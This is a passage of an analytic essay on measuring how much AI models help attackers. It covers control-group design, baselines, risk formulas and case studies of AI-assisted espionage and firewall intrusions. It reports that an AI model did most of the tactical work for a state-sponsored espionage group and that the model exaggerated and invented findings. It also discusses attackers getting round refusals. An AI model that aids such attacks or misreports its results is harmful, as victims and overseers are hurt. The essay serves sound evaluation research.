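Hong and colleagues published unusually strict rules for keeping AI help from the control group. They blocked AI sites and the AI summaries in search results, on the network and on the study's laptops. The control group could read online forums but not post on them, and had no email or messaging apps. Participants were not allowed to study the tasks at home, and the two groups worked in separate rooms so that people with AI couldn't pass on tips. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional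 AI use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Four is a minimum, because people who broke the rules have a reason to hide it. Some of Paskov's interviewees recommend letting participants confess without penalty at the end of a trial.

Putting groups in separate rooms can bias the results of laboratory work. McCaslin and colleagues warn that one person can contaminate shared equipment and ruin other people's samples. If that happens in only one group's room, it will look like an effect of AI, and can make AI seem either more or less helpful than it is. Failures that cluster around one machine or one week are a sign of contamination.

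Removing the cheaters from the results seems natural but can introduce a new bias. If people cheat because they are stuck, removing them leaves an unusually able control group, and the ratio is still too low. If the most determined people cheat, removing them makes the ratio too high. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis. As a check, researchers can then estimate the effect on people who followed the rules:

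effect = gap between the groups' success rates / gap between the shares who used AI

In the invented example, dividing 22.5 points by 0.75 gives 30 points, the true gap between 10% and 40%. The estimate depends on accurate data about cheating. If only 10% of the control group had admitted to cheating, it would have been 25 points.

Blocking access to AI during a trial doesn't remove what participants learned from it beforehand. A student who spent last year asking a chatbot about cell culture brings that knowledge into the control group. The ratio therefore understates how much AI has helped attackers in total. This prior learning doesn't bias a measure of what access to AI adds now, because attackers have been learning from AI too. The guidelines advise recording prior AI use before random assignment. Researchers could then check whether heavy AI users in the control group did better than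 the rest, although heavy users may also differ in other ways.

Participants also know which group they are in because, as Zhang and colleagues note, there is no placebo for AI. Control participants who feel cheated may give up early, which makes the ratio too high. Others may work harder to prove that they don't need AI, which makes it too low. Records of participants' time and attempts would show either reaction. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the two groups rated their effort and frustration about equally, so neither reaction seems to have been strong.

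In these cases, researchers should describe the control group by the tools it had, such as "a search engine with AI summaries blocked", instead of calling it unaided. They should also report how many people admitted using AI. If cheating is the only serious problem, they can report the ratio as a lower bound, such as "at least 2.3".

### Baselines that move

Even when everyone in a control group follows the rules, the group's results reflect only the tools available at the time. Paskov and colleagues distinguish between a control group, which belongs to one study, and a baseline, a reference point for comparing studies. One interviewee gave the example of AI coding assistants. Programmers already had software that completed their lines of code, so studies of AI coding assistants measure what the assistants add to that software.

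Anthropic's baseline for Claude Mythos Preview is the tools of 2023. An experimenter can't fully recreate them because the internet now contains newer research and more AI-written text. But suppose someone could recreate them and gave the same task to four similar groups, with the invented results below. 30% succeed with the new model.

| Baseline | Success rate with the baseline tools | Success ratio of the new model | Attempts ratio | Question it answers |
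|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2023 | 5% | 6 | 7.0 | How much has AI helped attackers since 2023? |
| Last year's best public models | 15% | 2 | 2.2 | How much did the past year's progress add? |
| Today's best free models | 24% | 1.25 | 1.3 | How much would releasing this model add? |

The model is the same in every row, so headlines of "six times" and "25% more" would both be correct. The steps also multiply. The ratio is 3 from the tools of 2023 to last year's models, 1.6 from those to today's free models, and 1.25 from those to the new model, which gives a total of 6. This works only if every step uses the same task and similar people, so multiplying ratios from different published studies would not give a reliable total.

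The third baseline is the right one for a company deciding whether to release a model, provided that attackers can use the free models for the task. Its weakness is that small increases can add up without any one of them causing alarm, which one of Paskov's interviewees called the "boiling frog" problem. For example, eight models in a row that each multiply the success rate by 1.25 would raise it from 5% to 30%. The baseline also gives a company a reason to wait until a rival has released something similar.

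A fixed baseline avoids this problem but eventually stops distinguishing between models. In the example, today's free models already have a ratio of 4.8 relative to the tools of 2023, so withholding a new model with a ratio of 5 would hardly reduce the danger. A government deciding how much to spend on defences should still use the fixed baseline, because it has to account for all the help attackers have, whichever model it comes from.

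An evaluator can recognise a moving baseline by comparing the control groups' success rates in successive trials of the same task. If those rates rise, the ratio can fall even while people with AI are doing better than before. The evaluator can address this by reporting the success rates themselves, with the date and the tools each group had, and by including an older model in every new trial, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6 in its virology trial of Mythos Preview. The older model has to remain available for this, which is one reason Paskov's interviewees want companies to give researchers access to fixed versions.

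The stated baseline and the control group don't always match. Gupta and colleagues define uplift relative to other publicly available tools, which include free AI models, but gave their control group a traditional search engine. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, and even that effect might have been smaller if the control group had been able to use free models.

The study also used some participants as their own baseline. They wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the improvement includes whatever a second day of work would have added. This makes the model look more helpful than it was. A group that spent the second day revising with only a search engine would show how much of the improvement came from the extra day.

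### Skills that no group of novices has

Some tasks need a skill that none of the unaided people have, so adding more people like them doesn't help. Evaluators can recognize a missing skill when everyone stops at the same step, extra time doesn't help, and people can continue once somebody supplies the missing part. If success is merely rare, novices fail at different points and a few succeed.

No true ratio exists in this case, so any number calculated by assuming independent attempts is too low. Calling the ratio infinite, as some analysts would, doesn't show how well the AI works. An AI that raises novices' success rate from 0% to 2% would have an infinite ratio, but most attackers would much prefer one that raises it from 5% to 60%.

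A lower bound is less misleading but depends heavily on the size of the trial. In the earlier example, where none of 30 unaided people succeeded, the success ratio was at least 4.2. If none of 300 had succeeded, the ratio for the same AI would have been at least 40, so these bounds are not a sound way to rank models tested in different trials.

The third option is to name the kind of expert the AI replaces. This is usually the most informative, because it identifies what attackers no longer have to find. Anthropic does this with its 0-to-4 scale, on which a 4 is the level of a world-leading expert. If at least a third of the experts had given Mythos Preview a 4, Anthropic would have treated that as a sign that the model could plausibly help create novel weapons. The median rating was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies that don't compare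 a model with humans to explain why and to give an alternative comparison.

These ratings are opinions about a model's advice, and good advice doesn't guarantee results. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the group with AI could use o3 but was no more likely than the group without AI to finish the core laboratory sequence. Calling o3 a replacement for a virologist because of its test score would have misled people about what novices could do with it.

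A trial could measure how many hours of a specialist's advice the AI replaces, instead of how many novices. Paskov and colleagues report that some studies already let the control group consult human experts. Researchers could vary how much advice different control groups get on a harmless practice task. In an invented example, novices with AI succeed 30% of the time. Without AI, they never succeed alone, but they succeed 15% of the time with two hours of a specialist's advice and 30% with ten hours. The AI then helps each novice as much as ten hours of a specialist's advice, even though no number of unaided novices could match it.

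Measuring AI assistance as an equivalent number of unaided attackers stops working when an AI agent does nearly all the work, as in RAND's retest. Cost per success is then a better measure.

### Participants who are not attackers

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use stand-ins. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 81% of the participants were undergraduates, whom the organisers paid by the hour. Some organisations test their own employees, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that staff at an AI company may have more technical skill than many attackers. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a persona with a life history and motives. A persona may help a participant plan as an attacker would, but it can't make a student as persistent as someone who has devoted years to a cause.

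Persistence affects the two main ratios differently. In an invented example, each attempt succeeds 10% of the time without AI and 40% with it. Paid participants try once, while a determined attacker tries five times. If attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of success is 41% without AI and 92% with it. The success ratio falls from 4 to 2.25, but the attempts ratio stays at 4.8. If unaided people always get stuck at the same step, persistence helps only those with AI, and both ratios rise. A trial of people who stop after one attempt could therefore overstate or understate the success ratio for attackers. Letting participants try again, and reporting results after each attempt, would show whether the ratio rises or falls with persistence.

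Studies usually offer bonuses for good results as a substitute for motive, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend. But bonuses give the control group a reason to cheat. Paskov and colleagues treat this trade-off as unavoidable, which seems right for studies that people do at home. In a supervised laboratory, organisers can pay generous bonuses and watch participants' screens for cheating.

Many participants are also poor at using AI, which makes the ratio too low for attackers who are good at it. One clear sign of this is that the AI does better alone than with its users, as Zhang and colleagues found. Another is that participants don't use helpful features. McCaslin and colleagues note that participants may not realise they can upload photographs of their experiments, and 40% of the AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial never uploaded an image. Training can help, but both groups should get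 it, as they did in that trial, because a course for the AI group alone might also teach its members some biology and make the ratio too high.

An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used AI would probably gain little from it, but might succeed after six months of practice. Another complained that people confuse how well people use AI for a task today with how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. A trial of ordinary users measures only the first. Separate results for the most experienced AI users are a better guide to the second, but few trials have enough participants for precise estimates.

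Refusals also lower the assisted result. Zhang and colleagues report that models sometimes refused to help with their long virology exercise, on which people with AI scored no better than people without it. The refusals may partly explain this, as may the paper that the organisers had given to everyone. The number of refusals can also change during a trial. One interviewee saw a model refuse far more often after an update that the researchers couldn't reverse.

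Refusals make the ratio too low for an attacker who knows how to get round them, but not for one who doesn't. The best solution is to report the ratio both with the safeguards on and with them off. If researchers can test only with the safeguards on, they should count the refusals and report how often participants got an answer by asking again. Hong and colleagues warn that even their results with the safety filters off may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, because tools and users will improve.

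### Whether to keep an imperfect baseline

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues come closest to recommending that researchers abandon the ratio. They prefer detailed descriptions to statistical tests, and argue that uplift is poorly defined unless researchers first describe the attacker's motives and resources. They also argue that regulators don't currently need a single unambiguous answer.

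Another argument for giving up on an unaided baseline is that human trials are slow. METR points out that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and two new models came out during the trial. Researchers can rerun an automated test on a new model in an afternoon, but another trial needs new participants. Paskov and colleagues add that a badly designed study can create false confidence, which may be worse than no study.

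The argument for keeping an imperfect baseline is that the alternative is usually someone's opinion, as in Anthropic's exercise comparing specialists with generalists. An imperfect control group at least shows what some people achieved under known conditions. If researchers repeat the trial under the same conditions, the change between trials is informative even when the measured level is wrong. Companies need an estimate of the size of a model's effect to decide whether to release it, even if regulators can wait.

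Researchers can keep the control group without publishing a ratio. Whether the ratio is worth publishing depends on the direction of the bias and the conclusion someone wants to draw. Secret AI use, unskilled participants and refusals all lower the ratio. If it is still high, the model probably does help attackers a lot. If it is close to 1, these problems could be masking a large effect, so a company shouldn't use the result as evidence that its model is safe. If the control group was also demoralised, the biases work in opposite directions, and researchers can't tell whether the ratio is too high or too low. They should then publish the success rates without the ratio.

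*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 recommendations that would prevent many of these problems, though nobody has yet tested whether following them improves trials. Paskov and colleagues don't expect any single study to settle how dangerous a model is, and want decisions to rest on several studies with different designs. For a new model, an evaluator might combine a trial of novices, runs of the AI alone and a comparison with a specialist's advice. Cheating by the control group would distort only the novice trial. If the AI does well alone but novices using it do badly, the evaluator should find out whether they used it poorly or couldn't do the physical work, because only poor use is likely to disappear as people get used to AI.

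## Using the ratio in a risk estimate and checking it against recorded attacks

Even a well-measured equivalent-attacker ratio covers only what an attacker can achieve. The resulting harm also depends on how many people attack, how often they try and how much damage each success does. A simple risk estimate multiplies these factors:

expected harm per year = A × T × p × H

where A is the number of attackers, T is the number of attempts each of them makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and H is the harm per success.

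### From one attacker to a year's harm

Suppose ten attackers each make ten attempts a year, a tenth of the attempts succeed and each success does $1 million of damage (invented figures). The expected harm is $10 million a year. AI then increases the number of attackers by half, doubles the attempts each one makes, raises the success rate from 10% to 13% and adds a fifth to the damage per success. Expected harm rises to about $47 million, because

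1.5 × 2 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 4.68

Each assisted attacker has as many successes in a year as 2 × 1.3, or 2.6, unaided ones, so the ratio per attacker is 2.6. Multiplying the original harm by 2.6 would give only $26 million, because that leaves out the new attackers and the greater damage. Using 2.6 as the increase in the number of attackers, and then also multiplying by 2 and 1.3, would count the same help twice.

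The errors multiply too, so if each of the four factors could be a quarter too high or too low, the product could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.4.

The chance of at least one success, which is what matters for a potential catastrophe, rises by a smaller factor than the average number of successes. If attackers average 0.1 successes a year and succeed independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 9.5%. In the example, AI multiplies the average by 3.9 but the chance by only 3.4, to 32%.

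### The SaferAI models

SaferAI, a research organisation, has applied this formula to cybercrime and espionage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models, with attackers ranging from amateurs committing email fraud to a leading state stealing weapons designs. Each model uses the four factors above and breaks down the chance of success by the steps an attacker has to complete. Murray and colleagues call an increase in p "efficacy uplift" and an increase in A × T "volume uplift". Efficacy uplift is the success ratio for a single attempt, so a trial could measure it directly if its task resembled the whole attack.

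The risk estimate starts with attackers who get no useful help from AI. It models ransomware attacks on small companies by 10 criminal groups with about ten people each. Each group makes 200 attempts a year, about 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. The total loss is therefore about $102 million a year.

The figure of 200 attempts is a rough estimate. Three ways of calculating it gave 150, 350 and 400, and Murray and colleagues chose 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500. To check the result, they calculated that each group would earn about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in this business earned at the same rate, they would collect about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024. This is a weak test, because 400 attempts would have given about $1.3 billion, which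 is also within a factor of two of the real total.

Murray and colleagues used expert elicitation to estimate the effect of AI. They invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. The nine estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and estimated again.

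Each expert had to make 50 such estimates for a single scenario, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary specialists.

The AI model also estimated the small-company ransomware scenario, so its estimates can be compared with those of the human experts. The table gives the model's most likely values, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

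| Small-company ransomware | With the AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Harm per year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

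The upper estimate of harm with late-2025 AI is about 200 times the lower one. Moving from late-2025 AI to AI that solves every problem only doubles the most likely figure. Refining a success ratio from 1.3 to 1.4 would not noticeably narrow the range between the upper and lower estimates.

The $103 million and the earlier $102 million are different kinds of estimate, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. Murray and colleagues instead compare averages with and without AI. On that measure, late-2025 AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for email fraud by amateurs. None of the four factors was the main cause across all the scenarios.

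The estimated risk fell for espionage by a leading state and for ransomware attacks on large companies, for two reasons. The AI model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. It also often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very high values and so lowered the average, even where the best guess had barely changed. The part of the fall caused by narrower ranges is a side effect of the method and is not evidence that AI makes attacks less dangerous.

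In the one scenario that both the AI model and the human experts estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts also estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times the model's figure. The estimates for the other eight scenarios, which came only from the model, may therefore be too low. Some of the experts' estimates were unreliable too. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked that figure, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

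Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, and SaferAI hasn't yet tested the models against real incidents. The AI of late 2025 is also far behind what attackers could use a year later.

### Whether to break the estimate into factors

A commenter on SaferAI's summary doubts that multiplying narrow estimates is better than asking experts how much damage they expect. If attacks become very profitable, their number may soar, and defenders may spend more as their losses grow. Experts can account for these reactions when they estimate total damage, unlike a model that treats the factors as independent.

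Assuming that the number of successful attacks and the harm per attack are independent can make a risk estimate too low or too high. Suppose, for illustration, that two futures are equally likely. In one, AI changes neither factor, and in the other it triples both. Each factor doubles on average, so a model with independent factors predicts four times the harm. The true average is five times, because the harm is either unchanged or nine times as large. If AI instead triples only the number of attacks in one future and only the harm per attack in the other, the average is three times, because the harm triples in both.

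SaferAI's researchers accept that the biggest drawback of their models is probably that they don't respond to events. But they argue that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who estimate a total directly may each have a different scenario in mind. They would like to try both methods and use the direct estimates to correct the detailed ones. That seems the best course, since a measured ratio can be used only in the detailed model. The direct estimates are still needed because only they include reactions that nobody thought to model.

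For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the research organisation GovAI studied destructive worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, and identified one difficult step as the main obstacle to making them. It then asked security experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI removed that obstacle for many attackers. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

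The estimate depends on how many attackers get past the obstacle, not on how many unaided people each one is equivalent to. In a small pilot survey in 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, GovAI considered the case where a quarter of moderately skilled attackers get past it.

If nobody has attempted the attack before, A and T are zero, and multiplying them by any ratio still gives zero. Murray and colleagues point out that an analyst then has to estimate directly how many attackers and attempts there would be with AI. Estimates for biological attacks would have the same problem, because so few attacks are on record.

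### A step that AI does not help

An attacker usually has to complete every step, so the chance of success can be low even when the ratio is large. In a hypothetical example, an attack has four independent steps. Unaided attackers complete each of the first three 30% of the time and the fourth 5% of the time.

| First three steps | Fourth step | Chance of completing all four | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
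| 30% each | 5% | 0.14% | 1 |
| 90% each | 5% | 3.6% | 27 |
| 30% each | 90% | 2.4% | 18 |
| 90% each | 90% | 66% | 486 |

If AI raises the first three steps to 90%, it multiplies the chance of success by 27, but more than 96% of attempts still fail. Even perfect help with those steps couldn't raise the chance of success above 5%. A trial that tested only the first three steps would produce the same ratio of 27 without showing this limit.

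When a later model also helps with the fourth step, the chance of success jumps from 3.6% to 66%. The AI model that made SaferAI's estimates predicted similar jumps. For attacks on large infrastructure, it estimated that late-2025 AI would help little because one kind of work was still too hard for AI, and that the chance of success would be much higher once AI could do that work. Anyone who tracks the ratio for a whole attack should also report the success rate of the hardest remaining step.

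That step can change. In the scenario that human experts estimated, the smaller obstacle of two late steps became the larger as AI improved. Some obstacles aren't technical, such as needing money or a criminal reputation, which AI doesn't supply. One view in the experts' discussion was that the hardest part of joining a ransomware business is being accepted by the people who run it, who may demand a deposit.

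### Why equal output is not equal risk

One assisted person who can do the work of ten unaided people is more dangerous than the ten, because a group of ten is easier to discover. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plot, by talking to a friend or attracting police attention. The assisted person then stays hidden 95% of the time, and the group stays hidden 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the time. If either would succeed half the time when not discovered, the assisted person succeeds 47.5% of the time and the group about 30%.

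Exposure also changes the equivalent-attacker ratio. In the earlier example with success rates of 10% and 40%, five unaided people making independent attempts matched one assisted person. If any member can expose the whole group, it takes nine. Adding members soon stops helping, because each one adds less to the chance of success than to the chance of discovery. No group succeeds more than about 39% of the time, so an assisted person whose success rate was 45% before allowing for exposure would have no equivalent group. This applies only to people who conspire. If five strangers attack separately, discovering one doesn't stop the others, and five are still enough.

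But using AI can also expose an attacker, because the company that runs the model may notice. If the provider had a 30% chance (an invented figure) of catching the assisted person in time, four unaided conspirators would match that person instead of nine. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computer avoids this risk, so the ratio for the same help can depend on where the model runs.

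Attackers may also choose not to use all the extra capacity the AI gives them. SaferAI's experts disagreed about whether criminals who could make many more attempts would want to, since more attacks attract more police attention. Attackers with a labour ratio of 5 might make as many attempts as before and work fewer hours.

### Defenders with AI

SaferAI's models assume that defences stay the same. Murray and colleagues left out defensive improvements because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, though they say the models could include them. In the first example, where AI multiplied the harm by 4.68, defenders would have to cut the success rate from 13% to 2.8% to cancel the increase. Halving the success rate would still leave the harm 2.3 times as high as without AI.

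In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders more time to strengthen their systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). In an accompanying programme, more than 50 companies used the model to improve their defences (Weiss, *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw*). The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws.

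How much time this gave defenders depends on what attackers could already do. Weiss notes that some security experts think older models could have found many of the same flaws months earlier if people had used them skilfully. A repair protects only the organisations that install it. The commenter on SaferAI's summary suggests that defenders' searches could do more harm than good if they reveal flaws faster than organisations can update their software.

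Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says companies should weigh the benefits to defenders as well as the risks, since many of the same AI abilities help both attackers and defenders. An equivalent-attacker ratio measured against a fixed target captures only the benefit to attackers. A trial could measure both by having people with and without AI attack a practice network while other people, with and without AI, defend it. If AI multiplied attackers' success by 4 against unaided defenders but by only 1.5 against defenders who also had AI, 1.5 would be the better figure for a world where both sides have it.

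The targets in cyber tests, such as the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, usually have no active defenders. The AI Security Institute also says that its estimates of how long a task models can complete apply only to tasks like those in its "narrow cyber suite". A success ratio from such tests may be much too high or too low for a real company. A live defender could stop assisted and unaided attackers equally often, or could mainly stop whichever group is easier to detect.

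### Ratings that look like multipliers

Ratings on Anthropic's 0-to-4 scale can't be used as multipliers in the risk formula. An expert who finds the model useless gives it a 0, and multiplying by 0 would mean that a useless AI eliminates the risk. Claude Mythos Preview's median rating of 2, labeled "force multiplier", therefore doesn't mean a doubling.

To get a usable number, Anthropic would have to ask a different question, such as how many similar experts without the model would produce an equally good plan in the same time. The answers would still be opinions, and specialists overestimated how many unaided novices would succeed in the large laboratory trial, so it would be wise to test the experts first on a task with a known result.

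Anthropic also scores people who misuse its models. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe a score from 0 to 100 that adds the threat the person poses, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They add because multiplying would give zero to someone who had made working malicious software but had no known victim. Adding is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate. But as they acknowledge, the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed, so an account scoring 60 isn't twice as dangerous as one scoring 30.

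### Accounts that Anthropic banned

Guru and colleagues applied this score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. They conclude that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

This comparison covers earlier and later users of AI but nobody who attacked without it, so it can't give an equivalent-attacker ratio. The share of accounts that are dangerous can also rise when their number doesn't. If Anthropic had found 100 dangerous accounts among 300 in the first half and 100 among 178 in the second (invented counts), the share would also have gone from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts with enough detail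 to analyse, and those accounts may not be typical.

Guru and colleagues remark that the median account used AI for 16 different attack techniques, which five years earlier might have indicated a well-resourced operation. This comes close to claiming that one person now does a team's work. But the comparison rests on an impression of what attackers used to do, and it counts the techniques people sought help with, not those that worked. The study also found only a weak correlation (0.27) between the number of techniques and the risk score.

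The data are more useful as evidence of which stages of an attack people use AI for. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used AI to develop tools before an attack, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. AI may have helped less with the later stage, or few of these people may have reached it. Either way, a ratio measured on preparation would be a poor guide to complete attacks by this group.

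### An espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It concludes that attackers can now use AI "to do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers".

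At face value, those percentages imply a labour ratio of between 5 and 10. That is right only if people working without AI would have spent the same percentage of their effort on the AI's share of the work. Anthropic inferred that share from the speed and volume of the AI's activity, and a fast program can do a lot of work that a skilled person would skip. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. As an illustration, if half of the AI's work was useless, the ratio falls to between 3 and 5.5.

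Anthropic gives examples in which the AI worked for one to four hours while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Dividing the AI's time by the operator's gives a ratio between 6 and 120. But nobody measured how long a person would have taken to do the AI's work.

The claim about entire teams therefore has no unaided comparison to support it. A useful comparison would be an earlier campaign that the same group ran without AI, with figures for how many people took part, how many weeks they worked, and how many organisations they attacked and breached. The group was well-resourced and professional before it used Claude, so the case is poor evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that less experienced groups could now do the same. Security critics doubted even the 80 to 90% figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage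 campaign*.

The case is evidence that using an AI model can expose attackers to a risk of detection that a team of human hackers would not face. Anthropic detected the campaign because the attackers were using its model, then banned their accounts and warned the victims.

### Intrusions into firewalls

The attacker described in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) had much less skill. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, found that a Russian-speaking individual or small group had broken into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in over 55 countries. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026, averaging about 15 devices a day. AWS thinks a campaign of this scale would previously have required "a significantly larger and more skilled team".

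AWS had unusually good evidence, because the attacker had left plans, software and notes on a public server. The files show that AI helped with every phase, but not what the same person would have achieved without it. AWS used its experience to judge how large a team the attack would have needed without AI. It based this partly on the amount and variety of custom software, which it would normally expect from a well-resourced group of developers. AI can produce a lot of code quickly, so the volume may no longer show how many skilled people the work would have needed. AWS also found that the software failed in unusual situations.

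The phrase "larger and more skilled" also combines two claims, that AI did the work of extra people and that it replaced expertise. The attacker's failures count against the second. The attacker usually failed against well-defended targets and moved on to easier ones, and couldn't adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan.

An unaided baseline for this case would have to include ordinary automation, since criminals were running automated attacks on poorly secured devices long before they had AI assistants. One person with such software might have reached many of the same 600 devices, which would make the ratio small. But if that person couldn't have set up the software, AI made the whole campaign possible. AWS's account doesn't show which is true. It suggests that the ratio varied with the target, and was probably highest for weakly protected devices and close to 1 for well-defended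 networks, where the attacker failed even with AI.

### Records that could serve as a baseline

Rough figures for unaided attackers already exist for one kind of crime, ransomware. Murray and colleagues collected them to estimate how many attacks ransomware groups attempt. Two convicted members of the LockBit group each carried out at least 12 successful attacks, one over three years (at least four a year) and the other over two (at least six a year). Other sources suggest three or four successful attacks per person per year.

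If investigators found that an AI-assisted criminal had carried out 20 comparable attacks in a year (an invented figure), the equivalent-attacker ratio would be between about 3 and 7. The comparison would still be imperfect, because convictions give only a minimum number of attacks and the people police catch may not be typical. This calculation can't use the 600 firewalls that AWS reported, because breaking into a device is only the beginning of a ransomware attack.

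Investigators could make future cases much more useful by publishing how many people took part, how long they worked and how many targets they tried. AWS may already have some of these figures, since the attacker recorded failures as well as successes. With the same figures for a similar group that didn't use AI, an analyst could compare successes per person for each type of target, instead of relying on an investigator's sense of how large a team the work used to take.
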